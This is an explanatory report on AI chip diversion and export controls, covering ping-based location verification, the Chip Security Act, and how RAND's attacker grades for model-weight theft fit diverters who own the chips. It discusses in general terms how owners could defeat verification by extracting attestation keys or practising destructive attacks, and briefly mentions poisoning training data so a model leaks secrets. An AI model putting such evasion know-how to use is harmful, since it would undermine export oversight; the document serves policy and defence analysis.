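# Grading attackers by capacity: from AI model-weight theft to AI chip diversion

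## What is chip diversion, and why grade the people who do it?

Chip diversion is the movement of an AI chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not cover. An AI chip is a processor that can do many thousands of the multiplications needed to train and run an AI model at the same time. The US company Nvidia designs most of the chips at issue, which are graphics processing units (GPUs). Customers usually receive them already mounted in servers, which data centres link together by the thousand. Training an advanced model takes a great many chips, so a government that controls who gets them has some control over who can build such models.

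### What the export controls cover

Since 2022, the US has restricted exports of top-end AI chips to China and a number of other countries (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, administers and enforces the rules. High-performance chips and the computers that contain them fall under two entries on its control list, 3A090 and 4A090. Exporters need a licence, or an exception in the rules, to send these items to a restricted destination.

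The restrictions change often. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) discusses the US decision to allow sales to China of the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the US government still allowed H200 sales to China case by case in December 2026, although Nvidia had stopped selling the chip there.

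In November BIS began requiring exporters to get licences for advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Secretary found a raised risk of diversion there (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The same rule deals with renting. BIS said it wants to stop firms from getting round the controls by remote computing in third countries (quoted in CBS News, 2026, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*). A customer who rents a chip gets much the same computing power, but the chip stays where it was, so nobody has diverted it and checking its location would not expose the arrangement.

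### How a chip changes hands

Few AI chips go straight from designer to user. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the routes they take. Some customers buy from Nvidia, and others buy from companies that build servers around the chips, such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo. Still others buy through distributors, which usually sell to resellers rather than to the final customer. There are only a few large distributors but many resellers, which are small firms spread across the world.

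Every sale along the way gives someone a chance to send the chip elsewhere. The chips are also mostly out of reach of US police and customs, because US companies design them but factories abroad make them. Erich Grunewald described the usual pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a third country, often Malaysia, imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on to China, and then the shell company disappears. The early sales are lawful, and the offence comes near the end of the chain. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

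Legal responsibility is harder to establish once a chip has been resold. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. Warning signs in a transaction do create a duty to inquire. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but proving a case against one may require access to company records abroad, and a criminal case may require extradition.

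BIS learns about diversion from licence data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and occasional on-site checks. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the bureau cannot reliably tell where chips end up after the initial export. Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

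A diverter is anyone who takes part in chip diversion, such as a supplier who ignores a warning sign, a broker who handles relabelled crates, or a data centre operator who runs the chips. Their skills and budgets differ widely.

### Checking a chip's location from afar

Location verification is any method an outside party uses to check where a chip is after export. Satellite positioning is poorly suited to this because its signals do not carry well into data centres and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that faking them costs about $200. Inspectors can visit sites, but this takes a lot of labour, and a 2026 US indictment alleges that smugglers staged dummy servers for one inspection.

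*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared five families of methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and ping-based location verification met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than the ping-based method in any of them.

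Ping-based location verification works like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, which is a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its attestation key, a secret stored in the chip that lets it prove its identity to an outside party, and sends the result back.
3. The server checks that the signature belongs to the chip in question and measures how long the exchange took.

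Half of the round trip is the one-way time. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, which gives an upper limit on the distance:

**D = 200 × T**

D is the greatest possible distance in kilometres and T is the one-way time in milliseconds. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a correct answer after 10 ms. The one-way time is 5 ms, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Hainan, an island in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. The timing does not show which building or country the chip is in.

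A real reply always takes longer than the ideal because cables take detours, networks get congested, and the chip needs a moment to sign. An owner can also delay a reply on purpose. These delays increase T, which only makes the chip look farther away. The owner of a chip in Shenzhen cannot use delay to make it look as if it were in Singapore, because the reply would have to travel faster than light does in fibre. An honest customer on a bad network may set off a false alarm, but a fast, correctly signed reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby.

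That evidence assumes the signal travels through glass. Radio travels about 50% faster, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would use 1,500 km as the limit for the 5 ms reply, which still excludes Hainan. IAPS also notes that private, uncongested fibre carries signals faster than the public internet normally does. This could mislead a system that estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but the signal still can't exceed 200 km per millisecond.

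The other assumption, that the attestation key has stayed inside its chip, matters far more. The timing measures the distance to whatever device holds the key. If someone extracts the key from a chip in Shenzhen, a computer in Singapore can use it to answer as that chip, and the timing will indicate that the chip is in Singapore. More accurate clocks or a denser network of servers won't fix this. The method therefore depends on how hard the key is to extract, which depends on who has the chip, what tools they have and how long they have it.

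The method also gives no information for a long stretch of a chip's life. A chip in a crate or a warehouse has neither power nor a network connection, so it cannot answer a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald name this as the method's main limit, and it matters because Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. The verifier would notice that a chip that should have started answering has not. But that silence could mean a delayed building project, a broken server, or a data centre in China that its owner keeps off the public internet, so somebody still has to go and look. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers, told Tavenner that location verification would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive.

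Location verification also has modest precision. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET figure of about 20 miles at best, and IAPS gives a range from 10 km to 1,000 km. That is enough to answer most questions about which country a chip is in.

Estimates of the cost differ. IAPS expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Yet Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. CSET later called the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which seems the safer description. The chips probably don't need new hardware. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's own documentation, they already contain the necessary key.

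### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the main attempt to make location verification compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the US bill in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a companion bill in the House. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original bill as requiring a "chip security mechanism" for chips in classes 3A090 and 4A090 before export, and requiring exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The deadline was 180 days after enactment.

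The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose a software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism. Periodic audits at the customer's site or ping-based location verification would count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists company attestations, which here are a firm's own statements about its chips and don't involve an attestation key. The bill might therefore end up requiring something closer to paperwork than the tracking mandate the press often describes.

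As of 5 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Its supporters had been trying since at least July to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence authorisation bill, and Beijing had denounced the effort (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). House and Senate leaders agreed to include all three. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to Faisal. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), reported that this was the first time Scott had signalled support for the bills. Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century, so enactment looks likely. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, and its wording on mechanisms could still differ from the March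 version.

Nvidia's position has shifted a lot. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, and the company declined to endorse the bill. It also stated that its chips contain no "kill switches" or backdoors, though ping-based location verification requires neither. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". In November Representative Foster said Nvidia's staff had told him the opposite in technical discussions. Newsroom America reports that they put nothing in writing and that the company did not respond to requests for comment.

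On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement. Cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, a free Nvidia tool that already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool estimates a GPU's location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Three days after the announcement, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he does believe smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

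The new requirement has gaps. It applies only to cloud companies, so it does not cover a shell company that buys servers to resell them. It also leaves the seller to check its own customers, whereas CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

### Why defenders grade attackers

No protection stops every attacker, so calling a chip secure means little without saying whom it is secure against. A seal that deters a warehouse worker will not deter a laboratory, and a chip that withstands attacks by a university laboratory may not withstand a state that can spend years on it.

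Writers on location verification do say which attackers a method can withstand, but only loosely. Avellar and Grunewald judge that checks on export documents, used alone, work only against actors of "low to moderate sophistication". IAPS considers the ping-based method open to manipulation by "moderately and highly advanced" adversaries, and adds that a central register of chips would put large-scale cheating beyond most non-state attackers. These judgements are sensible, but nobody can test them without knowing how many people, what equipment and how much money a "moderately advanced" adversary has. Two engineers could read the same phrase and build very different chips. The clause of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes has a similar problem. It requires "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted a chip, but doesn't specify which attackers the verification must withstand.

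A graded scale replaces such adjectives with a description of the attacker's means. A designer can then claim that a chip withstands attackers up to a certain grade, a test laboratory can try to break it on that grade's budget, and a regulator can write the grade into a rule. Grading also helps prevent overspending, because protection against the best-equipped states is expensive and is wasted if the people who divert chips are mostly brokers with forged paperwork.

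The best-known scale of this kind in AI security comes from RAND, a US research organisation, which in 2024 sorted attacking operations into five grades of operational capacity, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). RAND made the scale for the theft of model weights, which are the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities. Someone stealing weights has to break into somebody else's computers and copy a file, whereas a diverter has already bought the computer, keeps it in a building of their choosing, and can work on it for years with nobody watching. The scale may therefore not fit diverters.

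## How does RAND's scale grade those who would steal model weights?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) aims to give AI companies and governments a common language for security. It defines the five grades of attacker, estimates which methods of theft would work at each grade, and proposes defences to match.

RAND's team focused on weights because anyone who copies them gets the result of the training without paying for it. The team cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words of text.

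### The five grades

| Grade and title | People | Skill | Time | Budget | Existing infrastructure | Prior access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1:** amateur attempts | 1 | Some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
| **OC2:** professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | None |
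| **OC3:** cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure | None for outside groups; insiders have much less skill and money, but significant access to sensitive resources |
| **OC4:** standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience in several professions, such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast, with state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | No separate entry |
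| **OC5:** top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | Years ahead of the public state of the art, in the same range of professions | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, from decades of development, with the same state resources | Access from decades of development |

Human intelligence here means getting information or help from people, for instance through bribery. The budget covers only the specific operation. Tools and servers the attackers already had count as infrastructure.

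An operation belongs to a grade if it is roughly as capable as the description or less so, so the figures are upper limits. The titles are only examples, and the definition takes precedence over the title where they conflict. An experienced hacker who uses the same crude attack on thousands of targets is running an OC1 operation, and a skilled group that spends little effort on a minor target is running an OC2 operation. Similarly, a smuggling ring is not OC3 just because it is a crime syndicate.

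The scale grades operations, and one organisation can run operations at several grades. According to Nevo and colleagues, each of the top cyber-capable states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations reach OC5. They cite press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and a 2020 US defence budget that included at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations. One OC5 operation at its full $1 billion would cost more than a quarter of that sum, although the spending would be spread over several years.

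The scale is also cumulative. An OC4 operation can do everything an OC3 operation can, including what a disgruntled employee could do from inside.

The grades are unevenly spaced thresholds on a continuum. The budget limit rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold again to OC5. An operation with a budget of $50,000 exceeds the OC2 limit but has only a twentieth of what OC3 allows.

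Real attackers may also be strong in one respect and weak in another. One person with $5 million would be OC1 by headcount and OC4 by budget. The RAND team acknowledges that its scale combines several qualities into one grade, and advises readers to choose the grade that "best fits" and adjust from there. It gives no rule for weighing people against money or skill against access.

### How the team estimated what each grade can do

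The team interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion). They were six government specialists in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. Hardware security specialists were not a separate group, though some interviewees may have had that background.

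From these interviews and the published literature, the team compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. Most entered the list because the team found evidence that somebody had used them successfully. Others entered because most of the experts who commented thought them new but likely, or because several experts testified to cases that had never become public. There are nine categories:

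- running unauthorised code (4 vectors)
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords (4)
- undermining the access control system (4)
- bypassing the main security system (3)
- attacks specific to AI (5)
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps (3)
- unauthorised physical access to systems (7)
- supply chain attacks (3)
- human intelligence (5)

The team then scored every vector from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker, based on the chance that a single operation of that grade succeeds with that vector against a single target. A score of 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%.

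These figures depend on several assumptions:

- **The target** is an average technology company with only the most common protections. But if the point of an attack is to defeat a particular defence, the target has that defence. The scores for breaking into protected hardware therefore assume protected hardware, whether or not an average company would own any.
- **Success** means real progress towards the weights, even if the attacker needs further attacks to finish the job.
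- **The chance** combines three things: whether the weakness exists, whether the attackers can exploit it, and whether they would be willing to, given the cost and risk.

The last assumption makes low scores harder to interpret. Seizing a data centre by military force scores only 2 at OC5. Nevo and colleagues don't think this would be especially difficult for an organisation with an army, but it would be enormously expensive and would probably provoke serious retaliation. A low score can therefore mean either that an attack is too hard or that an attacker capable of it would choose not to try.

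The experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on the team's tentative scores and could argue in person at workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. The team overruled an expert only where known cases contradicted the expert's claim. The scores are informed judgements that nobody tested by experiment.

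### The scores for physical attacks

The physical vectors matter most for chips. The table also includes side-channel attacks, which RAND lists under access to data or networks. These attacks recover secrets from physical traces of a machine's operation, such as its power use, radio emissions or sound.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Penetration of physical hardware security** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **2** | **3** |
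| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Direct physical access to machines with sensitive data | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Planting infected USB sticks and similar devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Getting at devices off the premises, such as an employee's laptop | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Defeating digital locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

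Penetration of physical hardware security is the attack vector most similar to extracting an attestation key from a chip. It means defeating the protections of devices designed to keep secrets, such as smartcards and hardware security modules (hardened units that store cryptographic keys). The experts gave attackers up to OC3 at most a 20% chance of success, OC4 operations 20–40%, and OC5 operations 40–60%. Only two of the 38 vectors, military takeover and intentional backdoors in the access control system, have lower scores across the grades.

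Nevo and colleagues write that probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop the necessary expertise, but that skilled states can carry out such attacks. Their examples of these attacks include recovering keys that remain in a computer's memory, copying the code out of an opened chip, and disturbing a running chip so that it skips instructions.

The example of the opened chips fits the scores badly. It comes from MAME, a volunteer project that preserves old arcade games, and its members are far below OC4. Old arcade chips are far easier targets than modern security hardware. The volunteers also had physical access to the chips, and a thief of model weights usually would not have physical access to the hardware.

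The side-channel scores raise a similar question. Nevo and colleagues cite researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside the room with $3,000 of equipment. An OC2 budget would pay for that three times over, yet OC2 and OC3 both score 1. Presumably the experts had other obstacles in mind, such as the skill required, the difficulty of getting near the right machine, and the risk.

Nine of the 38 vectors score 1 for every grade up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. (The report's text gives the number as eight.) Four of the nine are physical attacks, and a fifth covers side-channel attacks. Going by these scores, a defender who worries only about criminals could leave most serious physical attacks to those who worry about states. The scores would lead to the same conclusion about diverters, unless it matters that a diverter already has physical access to the machine.

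### From attackers to security levels

RAND matched the five grades of attacker with five security levels. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Aim | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Likely to stop OC1 | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic incident response |
| **SL2** | Likely to stop most OC2 operations | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
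| **SL3** | Likely to stop OC3 | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
| **SL4** | Likely to stop most OC4 operations | Confidential computing, hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
| **SL5** | A plausible claim to stop most OC5 operations | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, strict limits on hardware suppliers, eight independent layers |

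Confidential computing uses protections inside the processor to keep data secret while the machine is working on it, even from whoever operates the machine.

The feasibility scores helped the team assign each measure to the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on the vector it protects against. Direct physical access first scores above 1 at OC3, so measures against it belong in SL3. Penetration of hardware security first scores above 1 at OC4, so measures against it belong in SL4. At that level, the team no longer trusts general-purpose hardware at critical points and wants hardware to enforce the most important security assumptions.

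Besides applying the rule, the team revised the levels in repeated rounds with the experts, because defences interact and a good system has several in case one fails. The team describes the result as a starting point for companies, not a standard or a compliance regime.

The cut-off in the rule leaves more risk than it may seem to. A score of 1 still allows a 20% chance of success for each operation. If ten independent operations each had that chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be:

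**1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89**

Nevo and colleagues point out that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success. But the rule that assigns measures to levels uses the score for a single operation, so a system could meet SL3 and still be unlikely to withstand a large number of OC3 attackers.

The aims also become more modest at the higher security levels. SL5 requires only a plausible claim that security would stop most OC5 operations, and in 2024 the team considered even that not yet possible. It thought some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy, probably with help from national security agencies.

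### RAND's cautions about the scale

The experts agreed fairly well about digital attacks, and more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Their opinions varied widely on physical access, human intelligence, supply chains and access to data or networks, and especially on side-channel attacks. Hardware penetration at OC4 and OC5 falls in both areas of disagreement, so its scores of 2 and 3 are among the least certain in the assessment. The experts were just as divided about defence. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

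OC3 combines hacker groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND grouped them because defending against them takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. Each OC3 score represents whichever of these actors is best at that attack, so the score for one vector may reflect a hacker's skill and the score for another an employee's access, and perhaps no real attacker has both. The score for direct physical access jumps from 1 at OC2 to 3 at OC3, probably because employees can walk in. Combining these actors makes OC3 awkward to apply to chips, since a data centre operator with smuggled servers has an insider's access but may have no hacking skill.

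The cost of an attack can also mislead security specialists, who often use it to estimate who could carry the attack out. Nevo and colleagues give the example of a $500,000 flaw that lets an attacker run code through Google's Chrome browser. Most of that is the one-time cost of finding and developing the attack, so a state that already has the tool can use it again for much less. An operation may therefore look cheap enough for OC2 when only a state could have mounted it, because the budget column leaves out the expensive earlier work.

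The RAND team suspects that its scores are generally too low. Victims discover only some attacks, and several of the government experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The team also assumes that states have methods no outsider has thought of.

The scores date from mid-2024. The team marked seven attack vectors, none of them physical, as likely to change very quickly: social engineering (tricking people into giving access), password cracking and all five attacks specific to AI.

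AI has since changed what less skilled attackers can do. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and gave 157 participants a series of cybersecurity challenges to measure how much access to AI helped. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in RAND's earlier study generally struggled even with AI, and that any improvement was statistically insignificant. But it finds that the AI available by April 2026 puts offensive cyber capabilities within reach of many more people than the 2025 models did, even without special expertise.

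The 2024 scores for digital attacks by OC1 and OC2 are therefore probably too low now. The definitions of the grades are less outdated because they describe what goes into an operation, not what it can achieve. They don't make clear how to count one person who directs a hundred AI agents, but they grade an operation by what it is "comparable to", so the agents arguably count as staff. The hardware scores may also be less outdated, since opening and probing a chip still takes equipment and experienced people, but neither RAND study tested that.

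### The 2026 version for algorithmic insights

RAND has already extended the scale once, from model weights to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). Stolen weights give a thief one working model, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the computing power and engineers to use it.

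Weights are also much easier to guard than insights. A large model takes up terabytes and can stay on a few servers, where a sudden large outflow of data stands out. An insight may be only a few lines of code, and it also exists in documents, chat messages and the heads of researchers, who can give it away in a short conversation. An attestation key is more like an insight in this respect, because it is small enough to leak through a channel with very little bandwidth.

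Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the 2024 definitions of the five attacker grades word for word and treated them as independent of what the attacker wants to steal. They also kept the nine categories of attack and the principle of one security level for each grade. In both reports, though, the attacker wants something inside an organisation that is trying to protect it.

The list of attacks changed considerably. It has 44 vectors, of which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 38 as inherited and six as new:

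- eliciting insights in apparently innocent conversation
- exploiting what former employees know
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over somebody's shoulder at a screen
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks information

The two lists differ by more than the six entries RAND counts as new. Password cracking and model distillation (training a copy on a model's answers) were among the 38 entries in the 2024 list but are missing from the 2026 one. Seduction appears only in the 2026 list, but RAND doesn't count it among the six.

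The category for access to data or networks grew from three vectors to nine, mainly because watching and listening are far more useful for stealing a small secret. RAND had treated a glimpse of a screen or an overheard discussion as at most one step in stealing weights, but either can be enough to steal an insight.

The scoring method also changed. Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. Three had expertise in hardware security and three in human intelligence. The experts judged whether each attack was feasible for each grade, and the team combined their yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5. A high score therefore appears to mean that many experts thought an attack feasible, whereas in 2024 it meant a high chance of success. If every expert thought an attack would work one time in three, they might all answer yes and produce a 5, where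 the 2024 method would give a 2.

The team also calculated "gap scores", which compare the experts' estimates of the attackers' capability with their estimates of the defences' strength. These showed where a security level was too weak or too strict. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full feasibility scores, but the appendix doesn't contain them, so outsiders cannot compare the two assessments line by line.

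The written findings do show some change between 2024 and 2026. Attacks through software suppliers scored highly for every grade of attacker in 2026, while attacks through outside code in a company's own software scored only 1 for OC1 in 2024. The difference could be due to the new target, the new method or two years of change in software. The experts considered attacks through hardware suppliers much harder for OC1 and OC2, because such attacks require physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence.

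The defences form five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which add measures to the corresponding levels for weights. A company can aim for different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. ISL1 adds little. From ISL2 upwards the main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that no single person or system holds all of it:

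- **ISL2:** teams share sensitive research only with those who need it.
- **ISL3:** the company sets up formal compartments with access lists, and software enforces the boundaries.
- **ISL4:** each compartment has its own encryption keys, so the keys to one will not open another.
- **ISL5:** the most sensitive compartments occupy separate secure buildings with separate staff and suppliers. Nobody works on the insights remotely, and staff may have to live on site.

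At the top levels, an attacker who breaks into one compartment has to start again for the next, so each additional compartment makes the theft more work.

The experts again disagreed about physical security, this time according to their backgrounds. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and protection against side-channel attacks were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states.

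## Which assumptions fail when the attacker owns the chip?

RAND grades attacking operations by their people, skill, time, money, infrastructure and prior access. It also assumes that the attacker is an outsider or disloyal employee trying to copy a file that an organisation is guarding. Seven assumptions that suit such a thief are a poor fit for a diverter who wants to fake a chip's location.

| | Thief of model weights | Diverter | The assumption | Who gains |
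|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Has to get in | Starts with the device | Reverses | Diverter |
| **Time** | Days to years, depending on the grade | The chip's working life | Weakens | Diverter |
| **Practice** | A failed attempt can end the operation | A failed attempt costs a chip | Reverses | Diverter |
| **Discovery** | Guards, alarms and logs are close by | Nothing is close by, but the chip has to keep reporting | Weakens | Diverter |
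| **Jurisdiction** | The local state usually sides with the victim | The local state may tolerate or help the diverter | Often reverses | Diverter |
| **Quantity** | One copy is enough | May need thousands of working chips | Reverses | Defender |
| **Duration** | Has to succeed once | Has to keep up a false location | Reverses | Defender |

### Access

People who steal model weights spend much of their effort getting near them. Six of the seven physical attack vectors on RAND's list are ways of reaching a machine or the building around it, such as breaking in or defeating the locks. A diverter, who already has the chip, needs none of these six but still has to penetrate the physical hardware security, which is the seventh.

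The low scores for that vector are a poor guide to diverters, because RAND's definition of feasibility includes whether the attacker can carry out any other attacks that have to come first. A group that could open a protected device but would struggle to get hold of one therefore scores low.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a small group has a 10% chance of reaching the hardware and, once the hardware is on its workbench, a 70% chance of defeating it. The chance of doing both is:

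**0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07**

Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of reaching a chip and then a 70% chance of defeating its hardware protections. The thief's overall chance is 7%, which RAND would score as 1. A diverter with the same skill already has the chip, so the chance is 70%, which RAND would score as 4. RAND's published scores don't separate the two steps, so readers can't tell how much of OC3's score of 1 is due to the hardware protections and how much is due to the physical security around the chip.

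Chip makers have also mostly prepared for attackers other than the chip's owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the work on chip security has aimed to protect users' secrets from other people. When the purpose is to check on the users, they may be the attackers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) calls this a "qualitatively different" threat and cites an earlier RAND report on Nvidia's H100, which found that the chip's security features were meant for clouds that several customers share and don't protect the GPU from physical attack.

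An attacker who owns a chip doesn't automatically have its attestation key. James Petrie told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key sits on the die, the piece of silicon that forms the chip. The key is tiny and hard to remove without highly specialised tools, but how well it would withstand a serious attempt is uncertain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges existing chips "likely insecure" against the most capable states, mainly because they don't appear to have gone through extremely rigorous testing.

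One response is to identify each GPU by a hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key, which someone with physical access could potentially extract. Tee and Happel propose this in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, and their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. An owner could still try to imitate the fingerprint, and re-identification tests do not measure how hard that would be.

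### Time

RAND's time limits run from several days at OC1 to years at OC5, but a chip diverter at any grade can have years. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip lasts around three years, or that a new generation of products arrives every two years. On those assumptions, a hobbyist who buys one chip has as much time to work on it as RAND allows the most capable states.

An attacker may start working on an attack before diverting any chips. A diverter can buy one chip lawfully as soon as a new chip model goes on sale, study it, and begin moving others only when the attack works. The maker can change a chip's firmware with an update, but a weakness in the circuitry remains until the chip is scrapped.

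But RAND's scale limits the number of people working as well as the calendar time. If "several months" means four, an OC3 operation of ten people puts in about 3.3 person-years, and one engineer who spends three years on a chip nearly matches that. At OC4, 100 people working for a year put in 100 person-years, which one engineer could not match within the life of the chip. Long possession therefore blurs the distinctions between the lower grades much more than those between the upper ones. Even at the lower grades, ten professionals can bring skills that one engineer lacks.

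The chip's lifetime also limits the diverter. If an attack takes two years to develop and the chip is useful for three, the diverter can fake its location for one year. O'Gara and colleagues add that if each new generation fixes the weaknesses of the last, attackers have to start again. But the maker has to find those weaknesses first, which is difficult when attackers keep them secret. Chips also keep some of their value after their successors arrive, as the continuing US controls on the older H200 suggest.

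### Practice

Someone planning to steal weights can buy the same model of server as the victim and practise on it, but can't buy the victim's configuration, staff or alarms. The first realistic test is therefore the attack itself, and failure may alert the victim. A chip diverter can practise on the same product as the target, and nobody else hears about the failures.

This makes very unreliable methods usable for research. Take an invented technique that ruins the chip nine times out of ten. A thief with one chance would probably not bother. A diverter who tries it on 22 chips has this chance of at least one success:

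**1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90**

After that success, the diverter knows that the technique can work and can begin to improve it.

Destroying chips has limited value to the diverter, though, because each chip should answer with its own key, and a key from a ruined chip can't fake the location of a working one. The diverter can reuse the method, but has to apply it to every chip without breaking the chip. This protection disappears if the maker has used one secret in many chips, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends unique secrets. The paper proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip, which would stop the chip from working unless it regularly received fresh permission.

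Defenders can also destroy chips in testing, and the maker has the design drawings. O'Gara and colleagues call for such tests because existing protections have had little testing on high-performance AI chips. They warn that outside researchers may struggle to do the work without the designers' cooperation. A designer's refusal to cooperate therefore hinders honest testers but doesn't stop a diverter who has money and a supply of chips.

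### Discovery

RAND's security levels rely on people and systems around the weights that might notice an intruder. SL2 requires guards at the data centre, SL3 adds frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices, and SL5 requires supervision of everyone who enters. A diverter working on a chip in their own workshop has no guards to avoid or logs to erase.

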